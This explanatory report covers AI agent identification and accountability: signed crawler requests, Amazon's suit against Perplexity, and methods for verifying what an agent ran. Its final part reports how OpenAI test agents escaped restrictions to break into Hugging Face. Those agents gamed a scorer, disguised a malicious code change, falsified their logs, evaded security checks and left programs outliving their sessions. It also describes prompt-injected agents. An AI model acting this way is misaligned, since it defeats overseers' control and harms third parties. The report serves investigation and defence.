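A signature on a request for an article proves nothing about how the operator will use the article. Once the site has sent the page, the operator can quote it in an answer, store it in a search index, train a model on it or sell it, and the site's log will be the same in every case.

Signed requests have no standard field for stating their purpose, because the IETF charter excludes "defining a vocabulary for the intents of bots". Operators can declare a purpose indirectly by running separately named crawlers for search and for training, as Cloudflare recommends. A signature can confirm which crawler is calling, but the site still has to trust the operator to keep the data from the two crawlers separate.

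A site could test this by putting an invented fact on a page that only the search crawler may read. If the operator's model later repeats the fact with web search turned off, the page is probably in the training data. If the model doesn't repeat it, the test shows very little, because models don't reproduce everything they were trained on.

Signatures wouldn't have exposed the Chrome-like crawler in Cloudflare's test, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Detecting crawlers that pose as people is also outside the working group's charter. Cloudflare argues in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that identifying a visitor as a bot or a human doesn't solve website owners' problems, which "require knowing intent and behavior".

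Rescorla proposed a different approach in an April 2026 draft. It would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. Operators would gain privacy, but a site that later found its content misused would have more trouble identifying who was responsible.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued in November 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as a normal Chrome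 browser.

The assistant works through the user's own computer. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Amazon sees each visit as coming from a customer's computer and account. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that such agents may be indistinguishable from the customer.

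Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*. Chesney found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the visits, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

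### What the appeals court decided

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The federal act applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

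A crucial fact was that everything passed through the user's computer, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose servers contact the website themselves. The court also considered only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

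The ruling did not settle whether an agent must identify itself or may pose as Chrome. The court found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether concealing the assistant made the access unauthorised. Amazon can still bring other kinds of claim, and a footnote preserves its right to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could use those terms to allow only agents that identify themselves, but the customer would be the one breaking them. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the possibility that Amazon could sue Perplexity's users.

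During the appeal, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. The court avoided that question by treating the assistant as the user's tool. That view makes it harder to say what an honest declaration would be. A string that names a browser is partly accurate, because the requests come from the user's browser. But it omits that software is choosing what to click and that another company is receiving pictures of the pages.

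### Rulings since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court, alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation is unproven. It matters because the August decision depended on how Comet works, and Perplexity holds the best evidence about that.

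At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had thrown out part of the amended case but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026), though Amazon still has to prove them.

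### Why an agent might stay silent

An agent that identifies itself may lose access. In Cloudflare's test, ChatGPT's crawler identified itself accurately and did not retrieve the pages. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, saying that Muse's access would breach the terms of use that customers had agreed to. Muse browses from cloud servers, not the user's computer, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity might not protect Meta.

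DataDome first saw signatures on Meta's requests about three weeks after the block. A signature makes it easier for Amazon to keep Muse out, but it could help Muse get into Walmart's and Best Buy's sites, since both companies have partnerships with Meta, and help them block impostors using Muse's name. Agents therefore have good reason to identify themselves to sites that welcome them, but sites most need this identification from agents they would turn away.

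A shop can partly protect itself by checking the action as well as the visitor. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the transaction. These measures work even if the shop can't tell whether a person or an agent is placing the order. They are of little use to a publisher, because a crawler's task is complete once it has copied the page.

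## Evidence that does not depend on the operator's word

A website can log the requests an agent sends it, but not what happens on the operator's own computers. Other outside parties have even less evidence. A bank that buys loan reviews from an AI company receives the agent's decisions and perhaps a log, which the company could have written itself. The company may also have a reason to provide less than it promised. Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that a provider can secretly run a smaller model than it advertises, and the customer sees only the result.

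Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that an operator would find hard to fake. A processor can sign a record of the code it runs, a checker can rerun the model, or the operator can supply a mathematical proof of the computation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a March preprint, treats these as alternative ways to show that an agent ran the model it declared. Other proposals require evidence that the action itself is acceptable, regardless of which model produced it.

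### A processor that signs for its code

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The operating system, and even the machine's owner, can't read or alter what runs there. Intel, AMD and ARM all have such designs, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chips that run large models.

Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check which program is running in the protected area. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how it works:

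1. When the program loads, the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and its starting configuration.
2. The outside party sends a nonce, a random number for one use only.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The outside party checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected.

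The nonce stops an operator from sending an old report that it saved before changing the program.

An action log could be much more trustworthy if the harness that writes it ran in a protected area. Dai and colleagues altered a harness to write false records. If that harness had been running in a protected area, the alteration would have changed its measurement, and anyone who knew the correct measurement could have noticed.

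The outside party still has to trust the manufacturer, its keys and the hardware's protection. Someone must also have read the code that the hash identifies. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, stresses that the evidence is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it. A bank that receives a hash but has never seen the program can tell only whether the program has changed since the last report.

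An attestation report also covers only what runs inside the protected area. External tools and services usually run outside it, so the report can't confirm what they did, even when the harness is protected. The operator could also run a second, unprotected agent with the same passwords, and the first agent's reports would not reveal it, so attestation can't show that nothing else acted.

### Tools added after the measurement

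An agent can gain new abilities while its code stays the same. In Zhou's example, an agent approved to write and test code acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The program that loads plugins hasn't changed, so the processor keeps signing the same measurement. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise argues that an agent's capabilities need attesting as well as the hardware it runs on.

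Zhou's remedy is a certificate containing a hash of the agent's complete tool list, including each tool's version, code and permissions. Whenever the agent requests access to something, software hashes the current list and refuses the request if the result does not match the certificate's hash. A person or organisation must then approve the new list. Hashing ten tools took about 5 microseconds. In a trial with five agents, all the checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged and raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs, but this is a mild test because Zhou designed both the system and the attacks.

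For a tool whose code is secret, the hash covers only the published name, version and interface, so it stays the same if only the code changes. Some tools also have no meaningful limits. Even if a certificate accurately lists "run shell commands", an outsider learns only that the agent can do almost anything.

Zhou assumes that the companies involved are honest and only their agents may be compromised, which is a more serious problem for an outside party. The company that deploys the agents can also keep the shared record of their interactions, and the design depends on that company leaving nothing out. The system therefore protects a company from its own agents more than it protects a bank from the company.

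### Running the model again

Replay needs no special hardware. A checker runs the declared model on the recorded input with the recorded settings and compares the new output with the original. One of Zhou's measures, CharMatch, is the number of positions at which the two texts have the same character, divided by the length of the longer text. The output passes if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

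Honest runs of the same model on the same prompt often produce different outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random from the likely candidates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always take the most likely token, but small differences remain because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. CharMatch exaggerates the difference because one extra character near the start misaligns everything after it.

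Zhou sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models from seven providers with the temperature at zero. The average CharMatch between two outputs from the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, with GPT-4.1 in between at 0.617. Across all nine, it was 0.538 for outputs from the same model and 0.114 for outputs from different models. (The paper gives 100 prompts with ten repetitions per model, which would take 9,000 calls, but counts only 5,400.)

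Those averages are far apart, but individual results overlap. At the best threshold for CharMatch, the share of honest outputs rejected and the share of substitutes accepted add up to about 43 percentage points, so one comparison is weak evidence. *DiFR* (2025) compares individual tokens instead of whole texts. Its checker scores each of the provider's tokens against a trusted copy of the model, then pools the scores of many tokens, because a single token rarely carries enough information.

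Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a replay could delete files or make a payment a second time. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording and replaying agent runs, replaces tools that would change something with harmless stand-ins unless the user explicitly allows them. Replaying the agent that said it would delete 40 files and deleted 43 could therefore support the claim that the model wrote those commands, but it could not show which files were deleted.

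The checker also needs the model and a record of the original run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) says to preserve the exact model version, software, hardware, settings and requests, among other things, but warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee an identical result. If the model is secret, the checker has to ask its provider to run it again. The recorded input must also be genuine. In Zhou's scheme, the sender of each message signs a hash of the message, so the agent can't substitute an input that would explain its output.

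That precaution fails if the sender is an agent that nobody can check. If a research agent passes its findings to a writing agent, for example, replaying the writing agent can show that it processed the findings correctly, but not that they came from the model the research agent was declared to use. Zhou therefore recommends putting the models with the most repeatable outputs in the middle of such chains.

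### How more checks help

Replaying everything costs at least as much computing as the original work, so a checker would normally take a sample. Suppose an operator has swapped in another model whose outputs would fail the comparison on a share p of prompts. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all of them do pass, the checker can rule out any p large enough to make that very unlikely. With α as the accepted chance of being wrong, the largest share that remains possible is:

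ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01, and the limits are:

| Prompts checked, all passing | Largest share of prompts that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.9% |
| 50 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.9% |

The calculation assumes that the checked prompts resemble the agent's real work and that the operator can't recognise them. It also requires every replay to pass, which suits only models with very repeatable outputs. An honest operator whose replays each had a 90 per cent chance of passing would pass 50 in a row about once in 200 attempts.

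An output can also pass while differing in the one place that matters. If a payment instruction is 1,000 characters long and an attacker changes eight digits of the account number, CharMatch is still 0.992. A checker of agents would do better to compare the fields of each tool call exactly and use looser measures only for prose.

In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) tested another way of adding samples, by rerunning the same prompt several times. A program measured how far the claimed answer was in meaning from each rerun and accepted the answer if the median distance was within a chosen threshold. On questions from a standard benchmark, it accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question, even with five reruns. More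 reruns measure the distance more precisely, but they don't help if a fabricated answer's distance is already within the threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each execution caught 19 of the 29 fabrications, while the best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9. These are small numbers from one artificial set-up, but they show that a checker should test replay against plausible false answers, not only against obviously unrelated outputs.

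### Proving a computation without revealing it

For a language model, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the private data behind it. Xia and colleagues describe the process, which has four main steps:

1. The operator publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and can't later pass off different weights under the same fingerprint.
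2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations.
3. The operator runs the model and produces a proof that it knows values satisfying every equation.
4. The checker tests the proof, which takes between milliseconds and seconds.

A bank could use such proofs to confirm that the same model had reviewed every application, without the AI company revealing its weights. The guarantee depends on cryptography rather than on trust in a chip manufacturer. But the bank would still need to know that the committed model was the one somebody had tested.

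The proofs take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to verify it. Xia and colleagues report that proving a run of a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Proving is slow partly because the operator has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

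Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026), a November preprint, reports a proving time 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's per parameter and token. At that rate, proving 2,048 tokens from its 32-billion-parameter test model would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds. Some of the improvement comes from a faster graphics chip, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but its source is a company blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed.

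Zhou proves only the comparison made in a replay, showing that the CharMatch score of two hidden texts reaches the threshold. This proof takes 174 milliseconds for texts of about 1,000 characters, compared with about 120 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model's run in a system that Zhou cites. But it doesn't show that the declared model wrote either text. A dishonest operator could submit the same text twice, so the checker has to trust whoever ran the replay.

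Even a full proof covers only the model's calculation. It can establish that the model wrote a command to delete 40 files, but not that the harness ran that command or that it ran no others.

### Confirmation from outside the agent

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on facts that no record of the agent's computation contains, such as whether a doctor's licence is valid. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026 preprint) proposes requiring an agent to collect signed confirmations of such facts before it takes a high-risk action. Many institutions already check people this way. For example, a pharmacist who checks a prescription for a controlled drug doesn't need to know how the doctor reasoned.

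One of the paper's examples is an agent that has finished a new software feature and wants to release it to users:

1. The agent declares that it wants to deploy to production. A program called the hub replies with a random identifier, such as int-7f3a, and a list of the confirmations it requires.
2. The agent contacts a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. Each signs a message with its findings, the identifier and an expiry time. The testing service reports that the tests passed and covered 94.2 per cent of the code, in a message that expires at 12:05.
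3. The agent delivers the messages to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure that no confirmation is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed with at least 80 per cent coverage, at least two people must have approved the code, and there must be no unresolved comments or serious vulnerabilities.
5. If every condition holds, the hub carries out the release or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise, it refuses. It logs the decision with the evidence.

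If coverage were 78 per cent, the hub would refuse. It would also refuse if the agent presented the testing service's message at 12:06, and the agent would have to request a new one.

The identifier prevents the agent from reusing last week's test results for today's release. Each service includes the identifier in what it signs, so the agent can't edit it afterwards. The expiry time limits how long a confirmation can stay valid after the facts change, although a licence could still be revoked or a flaw discovered in the minutes before the confirmation expires.

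The paper's sample message has no field for the version of the code. Unless the hub and the services link the identifier to one version in some other way, an agent could have a clean version tested and then release another. A working system would need to put a hash of the code in the declaration and in every confirmation.

None of this helps if the agent can act by another route. An agent that still has the server's password can copy the new code there directly, without contacting the hub. Salfeld-Nebgen's design gives the agent no authority of its own to carry out governed actions, but this holds only if the operator removes every other credential and route. The operator also chooses which actions to govern, and the hub doesn't handle the rest.

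The value of the confirmations to an outside party depends on who signs them. A software company often runs its own testing, code-review and scanning services, so all three keys may belong to the company under examination. In the paper's medical example, an agent that wants to prescribe a drug needs confirmations from a patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and the register of licences. Different organisations can run these sources, which makes them more independent, but the design still assumes that their information is correct.

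### A proof attached to the action

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an agent's action carry a proof that it satisfies a formal rule. The recipient doesn't need to know which model chose the action or how.

The method turns the rule into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false:

- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)²
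- "P and Q" becomes P + Q
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q

Because no value is negative, a sum is 0 only if both parts are 0, while a product is 0 if either part is 0. Squaring the differences keeps an error of −2 in one part from cancelling an error of +2 in another.

Suppose a company lets its agent make a payment only if the amount a equals the amount b on the invoice, and the recipient r is account 17 or account 42. The rule becomes:

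(a − b)² + (r − 17)² × (r − 42)²

For a payment of $118 to account 42 on an invoice for $118, the result is 0 + 625 × 0 = 0, so the payment is valid. If the agent tries to send the money to account 43 instead, the result is 0 + 676 × 1 = 676, so the payment breaks the rule. A payment of $120 to account 42 gives 4, so it also breaks the rule.

A compiler would translate the rule into a form that a cryptographic proof system can handle. The agent, or software working with it, would then produce a certificate that contains the proof and identifies the rule, the action, the public data and the proof system's settings. The recipient would check the proof and reject the action if the check fails.

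With only three numbers, the recipient could do the sum itself. The proof becomes useful when the calculation is long or some of the data is private, such as an invoice the company doesn't want its bank to see. But a certificate with a hidden invoice proves only that some invoice amount would satisfy the rule, and the agent could have invented one. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require the supplier's signature on the invoice, so the certificate would again depend on an outside party to confirm the data.

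The recipient must also trust the compiler and the settings, and someone has to decide that the rule is the right one. Gabbay calls this last problem the specification gap and says mathematics alone can't close it. It resembles the intent gap in signed purchases.

### What has been built

The proposals are at very different stages:

| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Commercial processors and cloud services | Zhou describes its use for agents but leaves the integration for future work |
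| Replay | Zhou's measurements on nine models, and Alimoğlu's on one artificial pipeline | Tests on agents doing real work for customers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's run | Several systems with published timings, for models of up to 13 billion parameters and more | Proofs that also cover the tools an agent uses |
| Outside confirmations | Salfeld-Nebgen's proof of concept | Measurements of delay, errors or resistance to attack |
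| Certificates of validity | A mathematical method and worked examples | A complete implementation and any timings |

None of these papers reports a large-scale deployment for agents. Protected hardware comes closest, because companies already sell it to keep data private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the commercial services as joint products of hardware makers and cloud companies, so a customer typically relies on both. In March, Zhou wrote that such hardware was unavailable in most online language model services.

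Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses a more limited form of attestation in production. Block issues credentials to its software only after checking properties of the running process, such as a hash of its packaged code. This helps Block keep impostors out of its systems, but it is less useful to an outside party because the checks are part of Block's own infrastructure.

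### Sound proofs from a redirected agent

These proofs, like a hijacked agent's credentials, can remain valid while the agent follows an attacker's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues consider an agent that has read a hostile text and begun copying sensitive data from a database. A protected processor would confirm that the approved code was running, since the attack changed the agent's input and not its code. A zero-knowledge proof could also confirm that the agent had permission to read the database, but neither check would reveal the theft.

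Replay has the same weakness. If the hostile text is part of the recorded input, the declared model will probably follow it again, and the outputs will match. But a checker who can read that input may find the text. Zhou claims only that the system's records help investigators trace such attacks afterwards, not that they prevent them. A zero-knowledge proof that hides the input appeals to operators because it protects their privacy, but it is less useful to investigators because they can't search the input for hostile text.

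The objection is weaker against rules about the action itself. Hostile text can lead an agent to send money to account 43, but the payment will still break a rule that permits only accounts 17 and 42. The text also can't make the testing service sign a false result. These checks limit what a redirected agent can do, regardless of what redirected it.

The proofs don't limit what the agent does within the rules. An attacker who controls account 42 could have the agent pay a genuine invoice twice, and each payment would satisfy the formula. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an agent could break a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and suggests human review of unusual patterns. Otsuka and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal behaviour and revoking the agent's credentials if it occurs. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing that the agent has changed course, which requires checking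 what it read and wrote as well as the proofs.

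## Reading agents' reasoning after the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators had to work out why. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems and found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online.

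The investigators could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, because OpenAI had kept them. An agent doesn't address this text to anyone, so it isn't a declaration of intent, but it is the closest thing to a record of motive that an investigator is likely to get.

### What Hugging Face could establish by itself

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*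 says Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruding agent's actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, according to the company's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's account therefore relied partly on records from the intruder's side.

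These records gave some indication of motive. According to a passage in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed, from their names and files, to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. This suggests that the agents wanted something related to the test, but it doesn't show whether they wanted the answers or information about how the test was marked. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that a later edit to the public account replaced a stronger claim about answer keys with one about apparent connections.

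Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. That fits the behaviour, but an intruder preparing a more damaging attack might behave the same way.

The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes how OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match is good evidence of who was responsible because each company had collected its evidence before they shared their findings.

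| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | What OpenAI's material added |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder reach? | Its own systems and the recovered logs | The agents' side of the same events |
| Who was responsible? | An AI agent system, model unknown | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How did the agents coordinate? | Commands placed on public web services | The message board inside OpenAI |
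| Why did they do it? | Five datasets apparently linked to the test | The agents' written reasoning |

### What OpenAI gave METR

The main outside account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis.

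OpenAI supplied a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is poor evidence of how many agents stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, which it found with a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

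OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers could request data from OpenAI but couldn't retrieve it themselves. They also couldn't question the research model, which had powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

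OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but admits that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

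### Tracing messages back to the agents

METR checked whether important agents were missing from the transcripts by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. The rest was missing mainly because some transcripts had gaps or ended early. The sample would miss any agent that never posted on the board, but searches of the transcripts suggested that only a small share of communication took place elsewhere.

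Matching messages to transcripts let the researchers compare what an agent wrote privately, what it told other agents and what it did. In one case where all three agreed, an agent gained access to an email account, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent reasoned that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access) and vetoed it. The first agent then wrote in its reasoning that it should not send the email, and apparently it didn't.

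In another case, an agent's stated intent conflicted with its actions. It used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, but described the change as temporary diagnostics. Anyone at Hugging Face who relied on that description would have thought the change was harmless.

The agents' stated reservations did not reliably predict their behaviour. They often wrote that the break-in was outside their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined it. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. METR also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

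### Looking for answers or studying the scorer

Each ExploitGym task requires the agent to use one particular weakness to break into a target program and obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

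METR concluded that most of the agents in the break-in mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. They could already get the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They thought they had to make the cheating look like a legitimate solution to pass, so they needed to know what the scorer would check.

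The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't using any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An investigator who knew how the test was really marked would have had little reason to suspect this motive from their actions alone, but the mistaken belief is visible in what they wrote.

Their actions also fit this explanation. Some agents set up small programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when they would no longer be there to receive the information. These programs could also interfere with the marking and make an agent fail its own task. An agent that wanted only its own answer had no reason to take this risk, so the agents that took it were probably interested in the scorer.

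For a more systematic estimate, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
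| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. Most agents expressed both motives, so the conclusion depends on which one the model ranked higher. Ranking them is difficult because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

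OpenAI's report instead describes the motive as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The high count for solutions gives this some support, but that motive doesn't explain why agents that could already calculate their flags kept going. METR's explanation is better, although the 60 and 30 per cent figures are rough estimates.

The agents' behaviour after they found nothing useful about the scorer could have provided another check on their stated intent. One agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found no link to the test's own systems. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

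### Altered transcripts and an unreliable reader

Some agents learned to make the harness record false results, so even the action log was not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain altered tool calls. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output as "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but acknowledges that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

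OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is compatible with METR's finding only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

The agents' reasoning may have been more trustworthy than their tool calls in this respect. The agents showed little interest in altering it, and one wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to read its reasoning has less cause to falsify it.

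Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and select passages for people to check. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it also made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and had powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the malicious code change, it didn't make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. Another copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The researchers found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

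The researchers found many cases of agents planning to avoid automated security checks, but only a few weak signs that they wanted to deceive humans. A model inclined to read the agents charitably could have missed stronger signs, which weakens the second finding in particular.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, for its own investigation. It ran the model on its own hardware after other providers' safeguards had failed to distinguish its investigators from attackers. A second model would have been a useful check on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, although it could also make mistakes.

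### Why reasoning is evidence of motive but not proof

Even an accurate reading of genuine reasoning can give the wrong motive, because a model may not mention what influenced it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding misleading cues to questions, such as examples in which the correct answer was always option A. Models often followed the cue but justified their answers in other ways. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer reasoning models also often used hints about the answer without mentioning them.

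Those researchers could detect the omission because they had planted the influence. Nobody had planted the influences in the Hugging Face case, and some may have come from training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for exploring systems outside its task, and that this behaviour had increased during one training run. An agent could have picked up the habit without writing that it had been rewarded for it.

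A more direct way to test whether reasoning affects an action is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues did this in an October 2026 preprint, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model moved through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down.

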